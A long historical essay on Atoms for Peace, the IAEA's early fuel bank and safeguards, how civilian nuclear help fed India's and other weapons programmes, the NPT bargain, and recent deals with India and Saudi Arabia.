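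The competition made it harder for either supplier to be strict. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviets were first to bring atomic energy to the "power-starved nations" of Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Knowledge was also spreading without any agreement. In August 1955 about 1,500 delegates attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where governments competed to declassify their research. France published its method for separating plutonium from used fuel. Afterwards only enrichment and bomb construction remained secret.

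### Why the bank stayed nearly empty

In February 1956 the United States set aside 20,000 kilograms of U-235 for peaceful use by friendly countries. At the closing session in New York that October, Eisenhower promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of it and offered to match whatever other members contributed before July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain pledged 20, so matching those pledges would add another 70.

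In 1953, equal gifts would have increased the American lead, but the United States was now offering 100 times as much as the Soviet Union. By Fischer's figures, it had only about 24 times as many warheads in 1952 and 11 times as many in 1960. If both countries had delivered, the United States would probably have given up the larger share of its stock. This would have changed little in practice, because the 5,000 kilograms it pledged came out of an existing civilian allocation.

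Only minute quantities of nuclear material reached Vienna, where the IAEA had its headquarters, and the agency never built a store for it. The Statute's article on staff says that "staff" includes guards, but the agency did not recruit any.

Nuclear power arrived more slowly than Eisenhower had expected, so few countries needed much fuel. Those that did found that buying directly from the supplier was faster than going through the IAEA and no more expensive. Many members of Congress also preferred direct deals, because these let them choose who received American uranium and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies. Even when a country went through the IAEA, this could be a formality. Mexico and Yugoslavia ordered power reactors through the IAEA to avoid being seen buying from a superpower, but the American equipment went directly to them.

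Sterling Cole, a former Republican congressman and the agency's first Director General, demanded without success that Washington stop undercutting it with these agreements. The agreements made the agency a poor supplier, but they don't explain why it failed to reduce weapons stocks, since the superpowers could have enriched more uranium however many customers it had. Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to shrink their arsenals.

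The agency instead trained scientists, sent out experts and equipment, and built a laboratory near Vienna that prepared radioactive standards for hospitals and other laboratories. According to the Wilson Center, it was mainly a scientific and technical body for its first decade.

### The first inspections

Inspection got off to a worse start than promotion. In 1958 the United States made a nuclear power agreement with EURATOM, the atomic energy community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and accepted EURATOM's own safeguards in place of the IAEA's. Cole protested to Eisenhower, and the American member of the Board cabled that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished" unless someone found a compromise. Strauss also objected to letting the Europeans inspect themselves. But the State Department and Eisenhower cared more about binding West Germany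 into a united Western Europe, and EURATOM, unlike the IAEA, had a working system.

The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support them, which was the chance of having them watch West Germany. For the next few years the Soviet Union sided with India. The Board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for a safeguards division.

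Canada and Japan broke the deadlock by asking the agency to safeguard three tons of natural uranium that Canada was supplying for a Japanese research reactor. The Board agreed in January 1959, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. Two years later it approved general rules for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. A natural-uranium reactor of that size could make about 25 kilograms of plutonium in 250 days, enough for about three bombs. The rules therefore covered some reactors that could serve a weapons programme, but did not cover large power reactors until 1963.

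The Board also weakened the right of access "at all times". Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice. The host government could reject a particular inspector and choose the routes inspectors took into and out of the country. Many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners examining their most advanced industry, and feared espionage. The Arms Control Association notes that the agency took two years to hire its first inspector and did not carry out an inspection until 1962. That first inspection was of a Norwegian "zero-power" research reactor, a type that produces almost no heat and so almost no plutonium.

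In June 1963 the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, voted for stronger rules and surprised the Board by saying that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French governor, attributed this change to the easing of tensions after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had also just fallen out with China after helping it towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the underlying cause was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. That is plausible, though in 1963 it was far from certain that IAEA inspectors would ever work in West Germany.

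With both superpowers in favour, the Board adopted a new safeguards system in 1965 for reactors of all sizes. It extended the system to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The United States began to insist on IAEA safeguards whenever it signed or renewed an agreement, except with EURATOM. Every partner but Japan objected, preferring American inspectors they knew to strangers who might come from a hostile country. They gave in because they still depended on American supplies, which shows that a supplier could use that dependence to get more inspection. By June 1970 the Board had approved agreements covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and four other plants in 32 states.

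Material was harder to account for in plants that handled it as liquid or powder. In 1967 ten inspectors tested their methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, and accounted for all but just under 0.3 per cent of the material passing through. That was a good result for a small trial, but the same error at a plant separating 3,000 kilograms of plutonium a year could leave up to 9 kilograms unaccounted for annually, slightly more than the IAEA's figure for one bomb.

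The larger gap was that inspectors went only to particular plants and shipments, so they could not tell whether a country had others. In 1962 and 1963 South Africa and Israel notified the agency that South Africa was sending Israel ten tonnes of uranium oxide. Israel promised to use it peacefully, and no safeguards applied. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to put their whole nuclear programmes under IAEA safeguards if West Germany would do the same. Norway proposed that every state without nuclear weapons do so.

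## How civilian help reached weapons programmes

### People, chemistry, reactors and fuel

Civilian help could bring a country closer to a bomb even if every item stayed where the supplier had sent it, because it also gave people knowledge, which inspectors cannot track the way they track uranium. India built its first research reactor, APSARA, in the mid-1950s from British engineering drawings, with imported valves and fuel rods. It produced only one megawatt of heat, far too little to make useful amounts of plutonium. But Sarkar (2022) points out in *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of India's nuclear programme, that Indian engineers did the construction themselves and learned from it. The United States also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists in the two decades after Eisenhower's speech.

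Knowledge of reprocessing also spread legally. France published its method in 1955, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American firms sell know-how they had gained on the wartime bomb project. Sarkar notes that reprocessing plants alarmed hardly anyone in the late 1950s.

The weapons risk from a reactor depended on its size and fuel. A large reactor running on natural uranium makes plenty of plutonium. Highly enriched fuel makes hardly any, but the fresh fuel is itself potential bomb material. The United States first planned to export small reactors running on low-enriched fuel, which largely avoid both problems.

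### The uranium exports

The plan did not last, because scientists wanted more powerful research reactors, which needed fuel with 90 to 93 per cent U-235. The United States began exporting this fuel in the mid-1960s, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). Some highly enriched uranium had gone abroad as early as 1957.

In January 2014 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported to Congress that the United States had exported about 22,600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Breaking Energy, an energy news site, reports that the material went directly or indirectly to 35 countries. Exports peaked in the late 1960s, and about 95 per cent of the material was exported before 1990, according to *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*, a summary of the commission's review.

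The commission's staff reviewed nearly 1,700 export transactions but could not fully reconcile the records for about 1,600 kilograms of material. Some foreign records no longer existed, so the gap is not evidence of theft. However, that much material would be enough for roughly 70 bombs, at about 22 kilograms each.

Soviet exports are less well documented. The Soviet Union also began with low-enriched fuel and later supplied research reactors abroad with uranium enriched to 36 or 80 per cent. Since 2002 a little over two tonnes of highly enriched uranium has gone back to Russia. The original exports must have been larger, because reactors consume some of their fuel and not all of the rest has returned.

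The United States at first leased its highly enriched fuel and required recipients to return it after use, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004). In 1964 it began letting countries buy the fuel, and it lost much of its control over what happened to the fuel afterwards. In 1996 it set up a programme to take fuel back. Matos (1994), in *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU*, had counted 104 research reactors in 41 countries with American-origin fuel of the types the programme would accept.

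The Department of Energy's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan* reports that, across the wider recovery effort, the department and its partners had converted 108 research reactors and isotope plants to safer fuel or confirmed that they had shut down. They had also removed, or confirmed the disposal of, nearly 7,275 kilograms of weapons-usable material, enough for about 325 weapons. Some of that material came from other suppliers, so subtracting the total from the 22,600 kilograms would not show how much American uranium is still abroad.

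No country is known to have built a bomb from exported research-reactor fuel. Iraq came closest. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to extract uranium from French and Soviet fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, but the Gulf War stopped the work.

### How India got its plutonium

In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. Canada paid through the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme, and hoped to enter the Indian market. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so it needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The United States supplied the heavy water, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, for "Canada-India Reactor with US heavy water".

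India promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. A State Department telegram (1970) quotes the matching clause in the American contract of March 1960, under which India was to use the heavy water for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The contract did not define "peaceful". The IAEA did not yet have a safeguards system when Canada and India made their agreement.

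India still needed a way to extract the plutonium from the fuel. In 1959 it bought designs for a reprocessing plant from an American company, Vitro, whose predecessor had worked on the plants that separated plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Edward Durell Stone, the architect of the US embassy in New Delhi, had introduced the company to Homi Bhabha, the head of India's programme. Because India built the plant itself, no safeguards applied to it.

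Bhabha had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. India had plenty of thorium, which cannot fuel a reactor by itself. He planned to burn natural uranium first, use the resulting plutonium in breeder reactors (which make more fuel than they consume), and eventually run a third generation of reactors on thorium. Sarkar argues that the programme's leaders pursued development and security together and deliberately kept the purpose of their technology ambiguous. If so, it matters little whether the civilian plan was a cover, because the plutonium could serve either purpose and the choice could be left until later.

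### From 40 megawatts to a bomb

CIRUS made about one gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, or about 40 grams for each day at full power. The annual total depended on how often it ran.

| Days at full power per year | Plutonium | Bombs at 8 kg each | Bombs at 6 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 kg | 0.75 | 1 |
| 250 | 10 kg | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 12 kg | 1.5 | 2 |

The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb allows for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. CIRUS could make enough plutonium for one or two bombs in a year when it ran well.

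In January 1972 State Department analysts judged that India could produce 20 to 30 weapons. That looks high for the CIRUS reactor alone. Twelve years at 10 kilograms of plutonium a year would give 120 kilograms, enough for 15 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each or 20 at the lower figure of 6, and the reactor did not reach that annual output at first. The difference hardly mattered for a first test, which needed less than a year's output. According to *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable (Schneider, 1974), Canada's nuclear regulators thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough plutonium for one device and record it as scrap or processing losses.

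### The "peaceful" explosion

In September 1961 George McGhee, head of policy planning at the US State Department, proposed helping India to explode a nuclear device so that a non-communist Asian country would do so before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

By 1970 American officials suspected that India was planning a nuclear explosion and would call it peaceful. In November they gave the Indian Atomic Energy Commission a written warning that using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive would break the heavy-water contract. According to declassified documents reported by Firstpost, an Indian news site, India replied that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons but was free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India directly. According to the National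 Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), he did so after India stopped releasing its plutonium production figures.

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device beneath the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* gives estimates of its yield ranging from 8 to 12 kilotons.

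India's legal case depended on the lack of a definition of "peaceful". It had promised to keep to peaceful purposes, and nothing in the American clause ruled out an explosion with a peaceful purpose. Peaceful nuclear explosions were a respectable idea in 1960, when the United States itself was running Project Plowshare, which aimed to dig harbours and release natural gas with nuclear explosives. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 banned states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives for any purpose, but India had refused to sign it. India could also argue that the treaty would hardly have needed this explicit ban if "peaceful" already excluded explosives.

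The United States replied that a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so developing one was, in the State Department's word, "tantamount" to developing a weapon. That is true as physics, but it is a weaker argument about what the contract meant. The United States sent its interpretation ten years after signing, and one party cannot normally redefine a promise on its own. The quoted clause also restricted the use of the heavy water and did not mention plutonium.

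Still, India knew from 1970 how its suppliers understood the promise, and it kept using their reactor and heavy water. Its stated purpose is also in doubt. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes a 2006 report by the arms-control specialist Joseph Cirincione as saying that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. If so, India broke the promise even under its own interpretation.

India had at least hidden less than its critics supposed. On the day of its nuclear test, Schneider reviewed its officials' public statements about nuclear explosions and wrote, "We find no dissimulation here." The officials had admitted that studies were under way but had avoided saying what would follow.

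### Israel and Pakistan

Sokolski, the former Pentagon official who called Atoms for Peace a political gambit, describes peaceful reactors as "bomb starter kits". His list of countries that used them to make bombs includes Britain and Russia, both of which had tested weapons before Eisenhower's speech. The list therefore works better as an argument against dual-use reactors in general than as a measure of the American programme's effects.

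Sokolski also cites Israel's reactor at Dimona, which France agreed to build in the late 1950s. French companies helped to build an underground reprocessing plant beside it, and Norway sold the heavy water. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but outside experts generally trace its plutonium to Dimona. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied a much smaller five-megawatt research reactor at Nahal Soreq, which started up in 1960 and was open to inspection. The American reactor gave Israeli scientists experience but did not supply the bomb material.

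Pakistan also received a five-megawatt American research reactor, which started in 1965, and Canada supplied a power reactor at Karachi. Neither reactor provided the material for Pakistan's first bombs. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided to pursue weapons early in 1972. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch firm, copied uranium centrifuge designs belonging to URENCO, a European enrichment company, and took them to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan then bought parts through suppliers in Europe and received a bomb design from China. It tested its weapons in 1998.

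Civilian help mattered more to Pakistan through the training and experience it gave people. Munir Ahmad Khan, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Commission from 1972, had trained under Atoms for Peace at Argonne, an American national laboratory. He had then worked at the IAEA for more than a decade.

### Iran, from the Tehran reactor to 2026

The United States supplied Iran with a five-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967 on highly enriched fuel. It stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. Argentina later converted the reactor to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent and supplied new fuel. When that fuel ran low and talks about replacing it failed, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent itself in 2010, saying the reactor needed it. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the enrichment work needed to make weapons-grade material.

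Iran got its centrifuge designs and parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network from 1987 onwards, not from Atoms for Peace. It developed the centrifuges at home and kept its main enrichment site secret until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. But the loss of American fuel gave Iran a plausible argument that it could not rely on foreign suppliers. A supplier that cuts off a recipient to punish it may also give it a reason to become independent.

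A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran reached 60 per cent in 2021. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing started. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kilograms of U-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of U-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for ten if it enriched the material further.

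The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended the inspections that had produced such a precise figure. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. A new war began on 28 February 2026. In the quarter before the Board's meeting that November, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot account for the highly enriched uranium.

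Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where at Isfahan the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, responds that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. He has a point about how the monitoring ended, but this does not explain where the uranium is. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched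 Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that Iran also refuses to send the uranium abroad under any peace deal. By mid-November 2026, large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no settlement.

### The case for the programme

Most countries that accepted civilian help never tried to build a bomb. *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a report by former American officials and academics from the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security, counts nine nuclear-armed states. Only one of them, North Korea, has joined the group in the past 25 years. This makes it hard to argue that reactors inevitably lead to weapons. But many recipients may never have wanted a bomb, so the record doesn't show that help made no difference. Statistical studies have tried to separate the effect of help from the effect of wanting a bomb.

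Refusing to help would not have kept the technology away from a determined buyer. Sarkar describes Britain, Canada, France and the United States competing for India's business. India objected so strongly to American safeguards that it went first to the British and Canadians. But in 1955 and 1956 the United States itself sold India 30 tons of heavy water for another reactor, outside any general cooperation agreement, hoping that wider cooperation would follow. When Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment after India's 1974 test, the Soviet Union filled the gap, though with safeguards.

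Taiwan is better evidence for the defence. Canada supplied it with a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor similar to CIRUS, which brought Taiwan closer to the bomb it was secretly trying to build. But Taiwan relied on fuel and protection from China provided by the United States, which used that dependence to make it shut the reactor down in 1988. India did not depend on any single supplier in this way, and it already had its reprocessing plant when others tried to restrain it.

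### The suppliers tighten the rules

The Indian test showed the exporters that they needed common rules. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London, and the group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had to work outside the NPT because France had not joined the treaty.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, closed most of the gaps that India had used. A buyer of listed nuclear goods had to accept IAEA safeguards and promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, peaceful or otherwise. Safeguards would also cover certain plants that a recipient built itself using transferred technology, such as a reprocessing plant based on bought designs. Members agreed to restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of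 a reprocessing plant to South Korea and later withdrew from a similar deal with Pakistan. The guidelines did not limit the suppliers' own weapons programmes.

Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required most recipients, including existing customers, to open all their nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station, which it had helped to build. France took over the supply. The United States also began converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel in 1978.

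The other suppliers did not require inspection of a recipient's whole nuclear programme until 1992, after Iraq's secret weapons work was discovered. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from this rule, even though India had tested more weapons in 1998 and still had not signed the NPT.

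## Whether civilian help was the price of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

### Two drafts and a list of objections

By the end of 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The two superpowers did not want any more countries to have them. In August 1965 the United States presented a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a negotiating body in Geneva, and the Soviet Union produced its own draft in September. Neither draft had an article on civilian help or required any country to disarm.

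The superpowers were mainly arguing about West Germany. The United States was considering a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies would own and crew together. The Soviet draft of the treaty would have banned the fleet, while the American draft would have allowed it as long as no additional state or group of states could fire the weapons on its own authority. The United States had dropped the plan by the end of 1966. The final treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them, which the United States interpreted as allowing American weapons on allied soil as long as Americans controlled them.

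The states that would have to forgo nuclear weapons had different complaints. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by eight non-aligned countries, calling for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India and Sweden wanted the treaty tied to specific measures, such as a complete test ban and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. West Germany, Japan and Italy were more worried about their industries, because inspectors would visit their new reactors and fuel plants but not those of their American and British competitors.

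In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The drafts included a short article on the right to peaceful nuclear energy, mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and left the inspection article blank because there was no agreement yet on EURATOM. Mexico then proposed adding a duty for technically advanced states to help others with civilian nuclear energy and a duty to negotiate on disarmament. Both went into the treaty, though in cautious wording. Sweden later had the words "at an early date" added to the passage on ending the arms race. In May 1968, during the last debate in New York, the superpowers widened the article on civilian exchange to cover equipment and materials as well as information, and added a reference to the needs of developing areas.

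The abstaining states also obtained other concessions. EURATOM's members could negotiate their inspection agreement as a group. President Lyndon Johnson addressed the complaint about unfair competition by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, though the treaty did not require this. The treaty would run for 25 years instead of forever, with a conference every five years to review it. The Security Council passed a resolution promising help to any non-nuclear member attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, although any of the five permanent members could veto that help.

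They did not get the test ban, the production cut-off or any limit on existing arsenals. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

### Who must do what, and by when

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it explodes one later.

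| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five weapon states | Not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-weapon state to make them | On joining | None |
| II | All other members | Not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive | On joining | IAEA inspection under Article III |
| III | Non-weapon states; all members when they export | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use; require safeguards on exports to non-weapon states | For founding members, begin talks with the IAEA within 180 days and finish within 18 more months | The IAEA, which reports breaches to its Board |
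| IV | All members, especially those "in a position to do so" | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and help others to use it | None | None |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | "At an early date", for ending the arms race | Discussion every five years |

Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, so having even one bomb is a breach, whatever the state's reasons. Article VI requires only that states negotiate on disarmament. It sets no deadline for an agreement and no limit on warheads, and a weapon state can say that it tried and that its rivals were unreasonable. The Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s, but Moscow was also negotiating with Washington during those years, so even that much growth was hard to present as a plain breach.

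Non-nuclear states have since tried to make the duty firmer. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them, and in 2000 the five weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but neither step set a deadline. The non-nuclear states had already given up their best leverage in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. They could have extended it for a short period and asked for progress before extending it further, but they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for political promises on disarmament, treaty reviews and the Middle East.

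### What inspectors could see

Article III went much further than the old IAEA rules, which covered particular plants and shipments. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, whose terms the IAEA's Board settled in 1971, a state declares all its nuclear material in peaceful use, including anything it produced without foreign help. Inspectors compare the state's records with what they count and measure at agreed points. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb before anyone could build one with it.

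Inspection works well for declared material and badly for anything a state leaves out of its declaration. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared reactors. After that programme and North Korea's were discovered, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional extra agreement. It lets inspectors visit places where no nuclear material is present, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, take environmental samples over wide areas, and ask to see undeclared sites (Arms Control Association, 2026). By the association's count, 144 states and EURATOM have ratified one. The five weapon states have versions that cover their civilian programmes but not their weapons plants.

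### Three accounts of the bargain

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, political scientists who have written about technology races, are among those who read the treaty as an exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. On this reading, the treaty continued the kind of bargain Eisenhower had started, in which the leading state offers help to those behind it, and finally put the lagging states' promise in writing. The drafting history gives this reading some support, since the superpowers left civilian help out in 1965, then added it and later widened it because other states insisted.

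Historical work by Dane Swango, another political scientist, supports the opposite view. Swango argues that Washington promised treaty members no special help and also supplied states outside the treaty. The wording of Article IV fits the first claim, because a supplier must cooperate if it is "in a position to do so" and decides for itself whether it is. Article IV also specifies no quantities, unlike the 1994 agreement in which the United States offered North Korea reactors in exchange for abstaining from nuclear weapons. That agreement specified two reactors with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts, a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. It collapsed before either reactor was finished.

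Swango's second claim is also easy to support. Spain bought a series of American power reactors in the 1960s and 1970s and did not join the treaty until 1987. Brazil bought one from Westinghouse in the early 1970s and joined in 1998. West Germany ratified the treaty in May 1975, and eight weeks later it agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. A country outside the treaty could even get easier terms than a treaty member, because it had to accept inspection only of what it bought rather than of everything. Most suppliers did not remove this advantage until 1992. The IAEA's technical assistance does not depend on treaty membership either. The Vienna Group of Ten, a bloc of mostly Western states, counts 146 IAEA members that have taken part in the assistance program. India and Pakistan, which never signed the treaty, belong to the agency.

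In a third account, civilian technology is secondary. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, describes the core of the treaty as other states forgoing nuclear weapons in exchange for good-faith disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, is a committed advocate of disarmament, but many non-nuclear governments describe the deal in the same way. If they are right, the treaty does include a form of self-restraint by the nuclear-weapon states, and civilian help cannot have been a full substitute for it. But the states that signed in 1968 knew that Article VI set no deadlines or numerical targets for disarmament. India refused to sign partly for that reason.

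Swango's case looks stronger than the simple version of the technology bargain, but Article IV still had value. West Germany and Japan already had reactors and suppliers, and they wanted an assurance that giving up the bomb would not mean giving up their nuclear industries too. Article IV gave them that assurance, which was closer to protection against a loss than to a reward for signing. For poorer countries, it was a promise of help that suppliers could interpret as generously or as narrowly as they liked.

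### Why three states stayed out

A state might have joined the treaty because an ally protected it, a superpower pressured it, or it did not want a bomb anyway. Ireland, whose diplomats had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958, was the first to ratify and has never built a power reactor, so civilian help can hardly explain its decision. The harder cases are states that could have built a bomb and had at least some interest in one.

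The NATO alliance probably mattered more to West Germany than the assurance of civilian nuclear energy, since a right to build reactors would not have protected the country from the Soviet army. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. It hosted American troops and nuclear weapons, and from 1966 it had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discussed how the weapons might be used. Many of its politicians still hated the treaty. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American scheme to strip Germany of heavy industry. Willy Brandt's new government signed in November 1969, when it was trying to improve relations with Moscow. Its statement on signing stressed both its reliance on NATO for security and its freedom to pursue every peaceful use of nuclear energy. Without the civilian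 assurance, ratification would have been much harder to get through parliament.

The American security guarantee to South Korea weakened in 1971, when the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops, and President Park Chung-hee began working towards a bomb soon afterwards. South Korea had signed the treaty in 1968 but didn't ratify it until April 1975, after Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a power reactor. Washington then threatened to withhold finance for another reactor, and warned that the alliance was at risk, if Seoul went ahead with buying a French reprocessing plant. Civilian supply clearly mattered here, but as something the suppliers could refuse. Nobody knows whether the threat over reactors would have worked without the one over the alliance.

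Sweden had neither a formal ally nor a superpower giving it orders. It had studied nuclear weapons since 1945, and in the 1950s its military planners considered an arsenal of about 100. By the mid-1960s the armed forces were finding that spending the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons would make the country more secure, and the governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb. Sweden signed in August 1968. American help had played a part earlier. Sweden had planned to get plutonium by running reactors on its own natural uranium, but the United States sold enriched uranium cheaply, for peaceful use only, which made that plan look like a poor investment. This help came before the treaty, through an ordinary supply agreement.

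Three cases are too few to settle the general question, and the explanations overlap. Still, Article IV does not appear to have changed a government's mind in any of them. Civilian supply had the most effect where it made a state dependent on its supplier or drew it away from a more dangerous technology.

### An exception for India

If civilian nuclear trade was the reward for forgoing nuclear weapons, it mattered whether countries that had not forgone them could have it too. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade between their countries, although India had conducted nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 and refused to join the treaty. The US Congress passed a law permitting the trade in 2006, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must open their whole nuclear programme to inspection.

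In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and to place 14 of its 22 reactors, existing or under construction, under IAEA safeguards, up from six. It reaffirmed its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and signed an Additional Protocol, which critics regard as weak, according to the Arms Control Association. It did not agree to stop making fissile material, and the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors. India was short of uranium at the time, so imported fuel for its civilian reactors could free more of its own uranium for weapons.

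Supporters of the deal could fairly argue that 34 years of refusing to trade had not disarmed India, and that some inspection was better than very little. But states that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities now saw a country that had refused the treaty's central duty get much the same trade. Pakistan asked for similar terms. The United States refused, and China agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an older contract covered them. Yet no member left the treaty over the exception, which weakens the case that exclusive access to civilian technology was holding it together. The commercial reward was also small. According to the Arms Control Association, no US company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

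### Saudi Arabia and the enrichment clause

Saudi Arabia is in a different position because it has already promised, by joining the treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons. It has no known weapons programme, but in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

American law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before US companies can export reactors or fuel. For more than a decade, Washington asked Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates had agreed to give up both technologies in 2009, terms Americans call the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia refused, and the Trump administration dropped both demands. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the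 two energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026.

The agreement does not hand over an enrichment plant. It sets out a series of steps, which the Arms Control Association describes from the text:

1. Once the agreement is in force, the two governments spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense.
2. If they then agree in writing, enrichment may begin at up to 5 per cent U-235.
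3. After a second joint study, the limit may rise to 20 per cent.

Most of the enrichment work comes early, so moving from the second step to the third would cut the work left to reach weapons-grade material by around two-thirds.

The United States would not share centrifuge designs. According to press reports, it might build and run a "black box" plant that Saudi staff could not enter. The association objects that information could leak through the study or safety regulation, and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. Davenport also cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the first study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to enrich alone or with another partner after ten years. That term may be in one of two confidential side letters.

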